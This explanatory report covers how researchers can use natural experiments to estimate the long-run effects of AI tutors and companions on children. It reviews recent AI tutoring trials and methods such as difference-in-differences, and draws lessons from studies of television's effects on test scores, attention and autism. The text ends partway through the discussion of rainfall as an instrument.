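# Natural experiments for studying the long-run effects of AI on children's development

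## What a natural experiment is and why research on children and AI needs them

A parent deciding whether a nine-year-old may talk to a chatbot, and an education ministry deciding whether to buy one for every school, both need to know how years of use will affect children's learning, friendships and mental health. Researchers cannot find out by comparing children who use AI with children who do not, because the two groups probably differed before either used it. They also cannot assign thousands of children to a decade with or without AI. They can instead look for a natural experiment, a situation in which an event or rule outside the families' control gives some children a technology and not others. For instance, one school district might ban chatbots while its neighbour allows them. Because the families did not choose which rule applied to them, researchers can learn more from later differences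 between these two groups than from differences between children who chose to use AI and children who did not.

People also use "natural experiment" more loosely. In an interview for WHYY's *How does AI affect child development?*, Robert Grundmeier, a paediatrician at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, said that "many of us are participating in this natural experiment" of finding out where AI helps and where it harms. In the research sense, a technology that reaches every child at once is nearly the opposite of a natural experiment, because it leaves no children without it for comparison.

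### AI tutors, AI companions and the children who use them

In this report, an AI tutor is any chatbot or program that a child uses for schoolwork, including general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT. An AI companion is a chatbot that a child uses for conversation, friendship, role-play or emotional support. A child may use the same product as both a tutor and a companion.

Many more American teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork than for casual conversation or emotional support. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 and found that 54 percent had used a chatbot for schoolwork, 16 percent for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. Pew's figure for schoolwork in 2024 was 26 percent, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), but the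 earlier question was only about ChatGPT.

Many younger children use chatbots too, even though the most popular ones officially require users to be 13. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), Supreet Mann described a national survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, as had more than a third of the 9-year-olds.

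None of this is a developmental effect, by which researchers mean a lasting change in skills, relationships or mental health rather than a better mark on one worksheet. The effect may also depend on the child's age at first exposure. Grundmeier distinguishes "de-skilling", in which children lose an ability because they rely on AI too much, from "never-skilling", in which they never acquire it because the AI always did the task. A fifteen-year-old who has a chatbot write an essay has written essays before, but a seven-year-old may not have.

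One worry about AI companions is that children may miss some of what they learn from other people. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, argue that children build empathy and resilience partly through friction with friends, who disagree, take offence and have needs, so that the two of them have to repair things. A chatbot has no hurt feelings to repair. Whether children lose anything by this is still an open question that few people have studied. They cite a review of more than 30 reports and policy papers on children and AI, in which only about one in twenty dealt with relationships and attachment.

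### The missing counterfactual

The effect of AI on a particular child is the difference between how she turns out and how she would have turned out without it. Nobody ever observes the second outcome, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to compare her with other children. This comparison is misleading when children who use a technology already differed from those who don't, a problem called selection.

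Selection bias is a serious problem in studies of companion chatbots. *The Child Development Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief from the Society for Research in Child Development, notes that socially or emotionally vulnerable adolescents are especially likely to find these chatbots trustworthy and emotionally close. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reported that children turn to chatbots when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. If companions made lonely children slightly less lonely, their users could still be lonelier than other children, and a survey comparing the two groups would make a mildly helpful product look harmful.

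With tutors, the bias often runs the other way. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 middle schoolers. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely scores spread among children; a gain of 0.26 SD moves a child from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.) But Barshay pointed out that the heavier users may have been keener on mathematics and might have done better even without Goblins. Researchers can adjust for earlier test scores and family income, but school records seldom include keenness or loneliness.

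### What three trials found

A randomized trial removes selection by assigning the tutor at random, so the groups should be alike at the start apart from chance differences. Three trials published in 2026 had quite different results.

For *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and its partner Fab AI tested Google's own chatbot in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in all. For eight weeks, teachers in a randomly chosen half of the classrooms built half their lessons around Guided Learning, a Gemini mode that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. Their pupils finished 0.26 SD ahead, which Google equates to more than a year of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. With only 48 classrooms, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, or from almost no gain to a very large one. As Google stresses,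 the estimate also reflects the combined effect of Guided Learning, teacher-designed lessons, work in pairs and class discussion. An eight-week trial cannot show whether any of the gain lasts.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a much longer trial, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly picked grades in which struggling pupils would spend their daily remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available beside each exercise. Assignment to the program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about the same as Khan Academy practice without AI. This may be because pupils seldom used the tutor. In the message logs, the median pupil wrote nothing to it on two-thirds of practice days, and asked for its help in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Because pupils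 used the tutor so little, the trial is weak evidence on AI tutoring, though it is good evidence on structured practice.

Access to AI appeared to lower students' grades at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomized 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 undergraduates, and gave half of them a chatbot that drew on their course materials. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the chatbot. Across all courses they were 0.29 SD lower, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The students were adults, or nearly so, which limits what we can infer about a ten-year-old. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD where instructors designed the AI tools themselves,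 so the Maryland result does not hold for undergraduates in general.

### Access and use

Each of those main results is an effect of access, meaning the average effect of a technology or rule on everyone exposed to it, whether or not they use or obey it. The effect of use is the effect on those whose use changed. A ministry buying licences for every school should care about the effect of access, while a parent whose daughter spends an hour a day with a chatbot wants to know the effect of use.

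Researchers usually estimate the effect of completing a program by dividing the effect of being assigned to it by the share of participants who completed it. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of the pupils in the chosen classrooms reached the intended 12 hours of use. Dividing 0.258 by 0.69 gives about 0.37 SD, close to the 0.38 that Google reports as the effect of completing those hours. This method assumes that pupils who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing, even from nine or ten. Google's alternative estimate from the same trial, 0.016 SD per hour, comes to 0.19 SD over 12 hours, which is half the effect.

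The Maryland result also looks implausible under the same check. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, pointed out that only about 15 percent of students with access ever opened the chatbot, and that some 40 percent of those used it for a single session. If the whole loss of 0.29 SD came from that 15 percent, each of them would have lost nearly 2 SD on average, enough to drop an average student to around the third percentile. An effect that large isn't believable when many of them used the chatbot only once. If the loss is real, Bartanen argued, access must have affected grades by some route other than use. Instructors may have taught or graded differently once they had the tool, or 30 instructors may have been too few for the lottery to even out their differences.

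Pupils often make little use of the AI tools they are given. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two elementary-school trials in which pupils had dedicated session time for an AI literacy platform. Nearly half of those without a human tutor beside them never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week.

### Why more trials will not settle it

Longer and larger trials would help, and someone should run them. They would still leave most of the developmental question open.

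AI products change too quickly for a trial to follow one version through a whole childhood. Google replaced the model behind Gemini partway through its own trial, and Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open by default in January 2026, during the second year of the Tennessee study. A tutor tested in a ten-year trial would be obsolete by the time the results came out.

The control group is a harder problem. The comparison pupils in Tennessee were already using other mathematics software, and no researcher can keep all of a child's friends away from AI for years. Friends matter because of spillover, which is the effect a technology has, through classmates, teachers or siblings, on children who do not use it themselves. If half a class spends its evenings talking to AI companions, the other half has fewer people to talk to. A trial that randomizes individual children within that class would miss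 this loss because it affects both groups.

Few trials so far have tested AI companions. In a November 2026 review for Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues described two trials of AI tools for well-being and social support, neither of which included children. In one, 134 university students talked to AI companions daily for 14 days and became more confident in social situations. The other tested a well-being app on college students for six weeks and found gains in resilience and social connection, but no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

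The wider literature is large, but most of it doesn't address long-run effects on children. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), an earlier edition of the Stanford review, searched 818 papers and found 20 with strong causal evidence, none of them on the effects of students' own AI use in American schools. By November, Walker and colleagues had 52 such papers from a collection of 1,686, and five of the new ones were on pupils in American schools. Most of the new papers were randomized trials, and most took place in universities. Some found that gains persisted, but their follow-up tests came only three days to a week later, far too soon to show effects over a childhood.

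Pooling small studies does not solve this problem, as one much-read paper showed. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results, covering 51 studies of ChatGPT. They reported a "large positive impact" on learning performance and, as GovTech noted, suggested that governments could promote ChatGPT in universities and secondary schools. The journal withdrew the paper on 22 April 2026 in a *Retraction Note* to Wang and Fan (2026), citing discrepancies in the analysis. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh, quoted in Landymore's *A Major Paper Claiming AI Is Good for Students Just Got Retracted*, complained that the paper mixed very poor studies with others too different to compare. Even without these faults, it would have provided little evidence about long-run effects, because the studies it combined were short.

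### Difference-in-differences

A natural experiment provides groups to compare, but researchers still need a way to estimate the effect. The basic method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed group. For example, if one of two school districts restricted AI tutors between two annual mathematics tests, researchers would compare the change in its scores with the change in the other district's scores.

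| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted district | 500 | 504 | +4 |
| Comparison district | 495 | 502 | +7 |

Scores rose by 4 points in the restricted district and by 7 in the other, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 4 minus 7, or -3, meaning the restriction lowered pupils' scores by 3 points. The restricted district's 5-point head start does not bias this estimate, because the subtraction removes any fixed gap between the districts. A superintendent who looked only at the restricted district would see the 4-point gain and credit the restriction. A journalist who compared the two districts only afterwards would also credit it, because the restricted district was still 2 points ahead.

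The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the rule, the restricted district would have gained 7 points, as the comparison district did, giving it a counterfactual score of 507. This is the assumption of parallel trends, which holds that both groups would have changed equally without the technology or, in this case, without the rule. It can easily be false. If the restricted district had been gaining 4 points a year for a decade while its neighbour gained 7, the restriction did nothing, and the -3 is an old difference in growth. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. A good match makes the assumption more believable but cannot prove it, because a new curriculum might have arrived in the same autumn as the rule. And if a district restricts AI because its scores have started to slip, the comparison again suffers from selection, this time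 at the level of districts.

The -3 is also an effect of access rather than use. Suppose the restriction cut the share of pupils using an AI tutor only from 60 percent to 40 percent, because many carried on at home. If the restriction affected scores in no other way, the average loss of 3 points across all pupils comes from the one in five whose use changed, and those pupils lost about 15 points each on average.

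The same logic can work even when a technology reaches everyone at the same time. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of an online mathematics platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Because every student gained access at once, the researchers compared types of problem instead of groups of students. Students could easily paste text problems into a chatbot, but graph problems were harder to enter. After the release, students spent less time practising text problems relative to graph problems, and also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. This is consistent with students skipping practice and learning less. The comparison does not measure ChatGPT's overall effect on their mathematics, and it becomes less useful as chatbots get better at reading graphs.

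Another design, regression discontinuity, compares people just above and just below a cut-off that decides who gets something, such as an income limit for a free computer. An instrument is an outside factor that changes people's use of a technology. Researchers assume that it affects the outcome only through that use, which is called the exclusion restriction. A sibling comparison compares brothers and sisters with different exposure, so that what they share cancels out. In a staggered rollout, a technology or rule reaches different places at different dates, so researchers can compare places that already have it with places still waiting for it.

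## The arrival of television: comparing places by year of introduction

Television reached American cities in different years, which gave researchers an early chance to study its effects on children. Around 1950, a toddler in one city might grow up with a set at home while a toddler in another had no signal. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) used these differences to test whether watching television in early childhood affected how well children did at school years later.

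The simplest way to study the arrival of television is to follow one town. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues did this in a small Canadian town that they called "Notel". They tested children there before and after television arrived, and tested children in two other towns for comparison. According to Gentzkow and Shapiro, the Notel researchers found no strong effect on cognitive skills and only weak evidence that television improved young children's vocabulary. An earlier comparison of two towns in western Canada, only one of which had television, had much the same result.

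When a study compares only two or three towns, anything else that happens in one of them can be mistaken for an effect of television. If Notel's school had hired better teachers in the year the signal arrived, nobody could have separated the effects of the two. Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the same idea to 136 American television markets, where a change in one town's teachers would affect the results much less.

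### Why cities got television in different years

Commercial television began in the United States in July 1941 but almost immediately stopped growing, because the government banned the building of new stations to save materials for the war. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued more than 100 new licences between 1946 and 1948, then realised that it had left too little space between neighbouring markets, so their signals interfered. It froze new licences from September 1948 to April 1952 while it worked out a new plan. A city that had just missed getting a licence could therefore wait years for its first station, for reasons unrelated to its children.

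The dates of television's arrival were not random, however, because the FCC gave priority to places with more people and broadcasters preferred places where people had more money to spend. Markets that had television by 1951 had, on average, five times the population of those that got it later, and 24 percent more income per person. Once Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for population and income, they found no significant relationship between a market's arrival date and its residents' schooling, age or race.

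Families bought television sets quickly once they had something to watch. Between 1949 and 1955, ownership rose from 8 to 82 percent among Americans who had finished high school, and from 4 to 66 percent among those who had not. In small surveys from the period, the typical primary-school child watched two to almost four hours a day. New technologies don't always change behaviour this much. The AI tutor at the University of Maryland, for example, was little used.

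### Comparing grades within one city

The test scores come from the Coleman Study, a large survey of American schools. Gentzkow and Shapiro used its results for 346,562 pupils, who sat the tests in the autumn of 1965. The twelfth-graders were mostly born in 1948, the ninth-graders in 1951 and the sixth-graders in 1954, so television arrived in many cities when some of these children were small and others were not yet born.

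Slate explained the design by comparing Seattle, where broadcasts began in 1948, with Denver, where they began in 1952. The table adds an imaginary city where they began in 1954. For each group of children, it shows the number of years, out of the five from age two to age six, in which they could have received a signal.

| City (first broadcast) | Grade 12 (born 1948) | Grade 9 (born 1951) | Grade 6 (born 1954) |
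|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle (1948) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Denver (1952) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Imaginary city (1954) | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose that each year of television lowered a pupil's score on the 1965 tests by 2 points. Denver's twelfth-graders missed two years of it, so their lead over Denver's sixth-graders should be 4 points larger than the corresponding lead in Seattle. In the imaginary city it should be 8 points larger. Because the comparison is between older and younger pupils in the same city, Seattle can be richer than Denver without affecting the result, as long as wealth raises every grade's scores by the same amount. This is difference-in-differences with grades in place of dates. The parallel-trends assumption is that, without television, the gaps between grades would have been the same in cities that got television early and cities that got it late.

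Gentzkow and Shapiro made this comparison with a regression, an equation that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

score(g, c) = β × TV(g, c) + α(c) + γ(g) + δ(g) × W(c) + ε(g, c)

Here score(g, c) is the average score of pupils in grade g in city c, and TV(g, c) is the average number of years they had a television at home between ages two and six. The quantity of interest, β, is the change in scores for each extra year with a television. α(c) captures everything about a city that affects all its grades equally, and γ(g) captures everything about a grade that is the same in all cities. W(c) is the city's population and income. Its coefficient, δ(g), can differ between grades, in case scores were changing faster in large, rich cities than elsewhere. The last term, ε(g, c), is the remainder.

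The Coleman Study did not record when each family bought its television, so Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated exposure from ownership figures for each county. If 10 percent of households had a set when the children were two, 11 percent when they were three, and so on up to 14 percent at age six, the average child had 0.10 + 0.11 + 0.12 + 0.13 + 0.14 = 0.6 years of television exposure.

Using ownership brings back the problem of selection, since counties where families rushed to buy televisions may have differed from the rest. To address this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used the arrival date as an instrument. They sorted cities into early (1948 or before), middle (1949 to 1951) and late (1952 or after), and predicted each grade's years of television from its city's group. They estimated β from these predicted years instead of the actual ones. Late arrival reduced preschool television by about 1.1 years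 for twelfth-graders and about 0.8 years for ninth-graders, compared with the same grades in early cities. The method assumes that arrival dates affected the differences between grades only through television (the exclusion restriction).

Nobody can prove that assumption, but Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for signs that it was false. Predicted exposure had no significant relationship with any of 12 characteristics of the pupils and their homes, such as their parents' education and whether the family had a car, even though the characteristics strongly predicted test scores. They also assumed that pupils grew up near the school they attended in 1965, which may be wrong for those who had moved. When they left out pupils who had spent most of their lives in another state or country, the estimate hardly changed. Later research has shown that some regressions using staggered introduction dates give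 misleading estimates when effects differ between early and late places. This problem matters in the dispute over Facebook's spread across American colleges.

### What the test scores showed

Each extra preschool year with television raised average test scores by about 0.02 SD, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.03 SD per year to a gain of about 0.08 SD, so television could still have done some harm. The average sixth-grader had about four preschool years with a set at home, and a loss of 0.03 SD per year would add up to 0.12 SD. For comparison, Gentzkow and Shapiro cite the Perry Preschool Study, a trial in which preschool education raised poor children's achievement at age 14 by about 0.25 SD per year of the program.

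The estimates were higher for subjects that a child might learn from television. They were 0.06 SD per year for reading and 0.07 SD for general knowledge, both on the edge of statistical significance, compared with about -0.02 SD for mathematics and almost exactly zero for spatial reasoning.

Television seems to have helped children most in households where English was not the main language. Each year of television raised their average scores by 0.08 SD, compared with 0.02 SD for other children. The estimate was 0.04 SD for children whose mothers had not finished high school and 0.01 SD for the rest, but the margins of error are wide enough that this difference could easily be due to chance. White pupils' general-knowledge scores, however, fell by a statistically significant 0.09 SD per year of television. This is one of 36 subgroup estimates, and chance alone would make about two of them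 significant.

The Coleman data also show how misleading an ordinary survey comparison can be. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared pupils who watched a lot of television in 1965 with pupils who watched little. Heavier viewers had significantly higher scores when the comparison adjusted for race and parents' education but not for signs of wealth, and significantly lower scores when it adjusted for wealth but not for family background. A researcher with only one of these sets of variables could have reported, with statistical confidence, that television was good or bad for children, depending on which set they had.

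The evidence on outcomes other than test scores is thinner. Gentzkow and Shapiro found no clear effect on homework, on how far pupils wanted to go in school or on membership of teams and clubs. Children with more preschool television later read somewhat fewer books in the summer, but this result was only marginally significant. The study does not cover the immediate effects of television, or its effects on children who first encountered it at age ten.

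### Sesame Street and Norwegian cable

By 1969 almost every American household had a television, but about a third of the population could not receive *Sesame Street*, a new programme designed to prepare preschoolers for school. *Early Childhood Education by MOOC* (Kearney and Levine, 2016) used this difference in access to study the effect of one educational programme instead of television as a whole. More than half of the stations that carried *Sesame Street* broadcast on ultra-high frequency (UHF), whose signals did not travel as far as those of the older channels and were more easily blocked by hills and buildings. Only 54 percent of households with a television had a set that could receive UHF.

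Kearney and Levine used census records from 1980, 1990 and 2000 to compare children who were six or younger when the programme began with children who were too old for it, in counties with good and poor reception. They estimate that young children in counties with better reception were 14 percent more likely to be in the right school grade for their age. The gains were largest for boys, for black children and in poor areas. Kearney and Levine found no significant effect on how much schooling people completed or on their earnings, though in the published version they describe the long-term estimates as generally imprecise. So the programme may have helped children start school well without changing their adult lives, or its adult effects may have been too small to detect in census data.

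According to Kearney and Levine, the programme's first evaluators, at the Educational Testing Service, tried a randomized trial in the first year by encouraging some families to watch, but it failed because so many children in the control group watched too. In the second year the evaluators chose places where poor families could not receive the programme, and gave a random group of them cable television or a UHF converter. Children in this group finished 0.36 SD ahead of the control group on a vocabulary test. According to *You Are What You Watch?*, a 2019 Upshot article in the New York Times, 93 percent of them watched the programme, compared with 35 percent of the control group. If viewing explains the whole difference in scores, the effect on children whose viewing changed was 0.36 divided by the 0.58 difference in viewing rates, or about 0.62 SD. That is probably too high, because the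 evaluators also encouraged the parents, who may have started paying more attention to their children's learning.

Norwegian cable television had the opposite effect. Norway's public broadcaster had a monopoly until December 1981, when the government allowed private companies to relay commercial satellite channels by cable. The companies reached different municipalities in different years, and *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2017) used these dates to compare children who grew up with more or fewer years of access. It examined high school completion and scores on the ability test that the Norwegian military gave to young men before conscription, which Norwegians often call an IQ test.

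Simen Markussen described an early version of the results in *Idiotboksen* ("The Idiot Box"), a 2016 column in Dagens Næringsliv. The analysis covered Norwegians born between 1974 and 1987 and counted how many years, from birth to 17, cable had been available where they lived. Each year of access lowered young men's scores on military IQ tests by 0.08 points and their rate of high school completion by 0.3 percentage points. There was no effect on girls' schooling, and the military did not test girls. The later estimate, reported in The Upshot, was larger, at 1.8 IQ points for ten years of cable, and came from comparing siblings to account for differences between places. Because the estimate more than doubled between versions, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

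Cable companies also started with densely populated areas, where laying cable was cheapest. If young men's scores were falling faster in Norwegian towns than in the countryside for some other reason, comparing municipalities would make part of that decline look like an effect of cable. Comparing siblings would not solve this problem if the decline affected younger brothers in towns more than older ones.

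### Why the results differ

The Norwegian and American results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian loss of 1.8 IQ points over ten years is 0.012 SD per year, on the usual scale where 15 points make one SD. The American study rules out only losses above about 0.03 SD per year. The comparison is inexact because Gentzkow and Shapiro counted years with a set at home before age seven, while the Norwegian researchers counted years in which cable was available at any age up to 17. Even so, early American television could have been as harmful as Norwegian cable without Gentzkow and Shapiro detecting the harm.

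The programs children watched must explain some of the remaining difference. *Sesame Street* taught letters and numbers, while Norwegian cable mostly offered light entertainment. The Upshot describes a similar result from Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, showed almost nothing educational. Children who grew up where its signal was one standard deviation stronger scored 3 to 4 IQ points lower on cognitive tests as adults.

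But content can't be the whole explanation, because American television in the early 1950s was hardly educational either. In surveys from 1952 to 1954, primary-school children's favourite programme was *I Love Lucy*, a comedy for adults. The effect of an hour of television also depends on what it displaces. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that in the 1959 comparison of two towns in western Canada, first-graders in the town with television watched for about an hour and 40 minutes a day. They spent 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio than those in the other town, 33 fewer playing, 20 fewer on reading and films together, and 13 fewer sleeping. That is 101 minutes in total, so television had replaced other activities almost minute for minute. Children probably lost little by watching *I Love Lucy* instead of listening to the radio for half an hour.

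Norwegian boys gave up more valuable activities to watch television. Markussen wrote in Dagens Næringsliv that cable increased viewing by 10 to 20 minutes a day, all of it light entertainment, which partly replaced educational programmes. Boys also read less, while girls did not, which may be why only boys became less likely to finish school. Fifteen minutes a day adds up to about 900 hours over ten years, roughly the lesson time in one school year. Markussen's comparison with schooling implies that an extra year of school raises these scores by about 4 points, so a loss of 1.8 points over those ten years is at least believable.

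Displacement also predicts that television should do more harm, or less good, in homes where it replaced more beneficial activities. Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this by using family characteristics to predict how often parents had read to their children before they started school. Each year of television was estimated to raise average scores by about 0.09 SD for children with the least predicted reading and to lower them by about 0.03 SD for those with the most. Neither estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the tendency for the effect to worsen as predicted reading increases is significant. Hernæs and colleagues also found the most negative estimates for boys from more educated families. The same pattern in two countries decades apart is encouraging, although both studies rely on imprecise estimates for subgroups.

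### What carries over to AI

The television studies suggest that AI's effect on children may depend on what they would otherwise be doing. An AI tutor may help a girl who would have given up on her fractions homework, but it may be worse than what it replaces for a boy whose father would have explained fractions patiently. An AI companion could replace an evening with friends or an evening alone watching videos. An average effect near zero could therefore hide gains for some children and losses for others, as it may have done with television. To find out, researchers need data on how children spend their time as well as their test scores.

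Researchers would also need to know what content children received from the AI. Everyone in a 1950s television market could choose from the same few programmes, and historians can still look up the schedules. A chatbot gives each child different answers, and the conversations are usually private. Without access to those conversations, researchers may be able to show that a chatbot affected children but not explain why.

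Comparing whole cities captures spillovers that a trial of individual children would miss. If television kept so many children indoors that those without a set had nobody to play with, the city's average would include that loss. However, Gentzkow and Shapiro convert the city's average into an effect per year of television at home, which attributes any effect on children without a set to those who had one.

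A similar study of AI would need records of when the technology arrived in each place and where children lived when they were small. It would also need comparable test results from years later, and enough places for adequate statistical power. Gentzkow and Shapiro could reconstruct television's arrival dates from old industry yearbooks, and they were fortunate that hundreds of thousands of pupils had been tested in 1965 and the results kept. School test records might be enough to study AI tutors, but studying AI companions would require repeated measures of friendship and mental health, for which membership of teams and clubs is a poor substitute.

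Even a perfect study of this kind measures the effects of a technology's first version, so its results would be as out of date as those of a ten-year trial. Gentzkow and Shapiro stress that their results apply to television of the 1950s, before *Sesame Street* existed.

The largest obstacle is that nothing like the licensing freeze delayed chatbots. ChatGPT became available in most countries at almost the same time in late 2022, and Seattle and Denver got it on the same day. Researchers can't instead compare families by how quickly they took it up, because that would bring back the selection problem that Gentzkow and Shapiro used station dates to avoid. To compare places, researchers will need later dates that families did not choose, such as the day a school system introduced or banned an AI tutor.

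## Television, attention problems and autism: how two studies were challenged

Researchers who have no such dates often either compare children with different habits in an ordinary survey, adjusting for family background, or look for an instrument. A much-cited study of television and attention problems used the survey method, while a study of television and autism used rainfall as an instrument. Critics soon challenged both, for different reasons, and researchers studying children's use of AI could easily repeat either mistake.

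### Attention problems at age seven

*Early television exposure and subsequent attentional problems in children* (Christakis et al., 2004) used data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a large American survey that follows families for many years. The data included television viewing figures for 1,278 children at age one and 1,345 at age three. The researchers counted a child as having attention problems if the child scored above a cut-off on the survey's hyperactivity scale at age seven.

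Each extra hour of television a day, at either age, was associated with 9 percent higher odds of attention problems. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the risk itself rises by less than 9 percent. If 10 in 100 children would otherwise have attention problems, the number would be about 10.8 with one more hour a day and about 12.6 with three more.

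The finding quickly became part of the advice to parents. In Education Week's *Special Education* (2004), experts took it as support for the American Academy of Pediatrics' existing recommendation of no television before age two. Christakis called the result an "association", but a parent who turned off the television because of it was assuming that television caused the problems.

The original analysis also assumed that every extra hour raised the odds by the same proportion. Foster and Watkins reanalysed the survey in 2010 without this assumption and found that any link existed only at very high levels of viewing. Even that link disappeared when they adjusted for two more background characteristics. *A Review of Evidence on the Role of Digital Technology* (2021) lists their study among several that failed to reproduce the link for moderate viewing.

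### Running hundreds of analyses

A defender of the original study could have objected to Foster and Watkins's own analytic choices. McBee, Brand and Dixon (2021), in *Challenging the Link Between Early Childhood Television Exposure and Later Attention Problems*, tried to address this problem with a multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the decisions on which reasonable analysts could differ, then run the analysis under many combinations of them. They ran 848 models on 2,108 children from the same survey. Some models used the full attention score, while others split children into those with and without problems. Some used propensity scores, which estimate from a child's background how likely she was to watch a lot of television, so that researchers can compare heavy and light viewers with the same estimated likelihood.

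Only 166 of the 848 models (19.6 percent) showed a statistically significant link, and McBee and colleagues thought most of those 166 relied on questionable choices.

An earlier and smaller version of the work, a 2019 conference poster with the same main title, shows how much one choice can matter. Christakis and colleagues had put the cut-off for attention problems at a score of 120. Nothing in theory favours 120 over 115 or 125, so Brand, Dixon and McBee ran 42 analyses with cut-offs from 110 to 130. They found significant effects only at 123 and 124. A child who scores 122 is hardly different from one who scores 123, but moving the line shifts a few children from one group to the other. When only a hundred or so children are above the line, those few can decide whether a result is significant. (The poster's total of four significant results out of 82 seems to leave out the ones at 123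 and 124.)

The 19.6 percent figure depends on how many weak models the researchers included, and it is not the probability that television harms attention. It is well above the roughly 5 percent that chance would produce in independent tests, but these tests are far from independent. They all use the same children, so one quirk in the data can affect dozens of models at once. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers attributed the few positive results to oddities in the data set.

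Bryan and colleagues (2019) warned in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that a replicator's choices can also hide a real effect. An analyst could hide an effect of television by adjusting for something that television itself changed, such as how much a mother reads to her child. The 2019 poster's conclusion that early television has "no real effect" on later attention goes further than the evidence allows. The 2021 paper's conclusion is more careful, claiming only that these data provide no compelling evidence of harm. Researchers have since had similar arguments about smartphones, where the answer again depended partly on the choice of statistical model.

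Running many models shows whether a result is fragile, but it does not remove selection. If no one recorded a characteristic that affects both viewing and attention, all 848 models could give the same wrong result. This is a concern because the poster reports that young children with a difficult temperament, meaning a short attention span and strong negative reactions, watched more television. Exhausted parents may put a toddler who is already restless in front of a screen.

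Murray, Casey and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of tv/video viewing hours on later ADHD symptoms*, looked for this kind of leftover selection in a large British survey. They compared three-year-olds who watched more than three hours of television a day with those who watched one to three. At age five, the heavier viewers scored 0.60 points higher on a ten-point scale of hyperactivity and inattention. The gap shrank to 0.35 points, or about 0.15 SD, after the researchers adjusted for temperament, poverty, parents' mental health and other characteristics. Oddly, the few children who watched no television had an even larger excess of symptoms, 1.08 points.

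To test whether that was a real effect, the researchers used a negative control. They repeated the analysis with an outcome that television should barely affect, how kind and helpful the child was. The children who watched no television differed on this outcome too, so they probably differed from other children in some way that the survey had missed. Murray and colleagues did not report such a difference for the heavy viewers, so a small harmful effect of heavy viewing remains possible. However, the viewing groups were still poorly matched on parents' education, which the final model could only partly correct. Murray and colleagues call for trials.

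### Rain as an instrument

The direction of causation is even harder to establish for autism. If autistic children watch more television, television may have contributed to their autism, or their autism may have drawn them to television. An instrument can separate the two explanations if it affects how much children watch but is unrelated to the children's own characteristics.

The Vietnam draft lottery is an example of a good natural experiment. Whitehouse (2007), in the Wall Street Journal article *Is an Economist Qualified To Solve Puzzle of Autism?*, describes how the economist Joshua Angrist used it to study whether military service lowered men's later earnings. Men who volunteered may already have had poor prospects, but the lottery assigned numbers at random. Angrist found that white men with low numbers, who could be drafted, earned less many years later. Even a lottery can violate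 the exclusion restriction, though. If some men with low numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft, the lottery also affected their earnings through education.

Waldman, Nicholson and Adilov (2006), in *Does Television Cause Autism?*, used rain and snow as a natural experiment instead of a lottery. Michael Waldman, an economist at Cornell University, became interested in the question after his son was diagnosed with autism and then recovered, having watched much less television in the meantime. The researchers thought television might trigger autism in a small group of genetically vulnerable children.

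The researchers first checked that young children watch more television when it rains. *Does Watching Television Trigger Autism?* (2011), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that in a national survey of how Americans spend their time, children under three watched 27 minutes more television on a day with an inch of precipitation than on a dry day. The researchers then compared autism rates with precipitation across counties in California, Oregon and Washington, and found more autism in wetter counties. *When It Rains*, in Cornell Alumni Magazine, reports that the western counties of Oregon and Washington had four times as much precipitation as the eastern ones and 2.2 times the autism rate.

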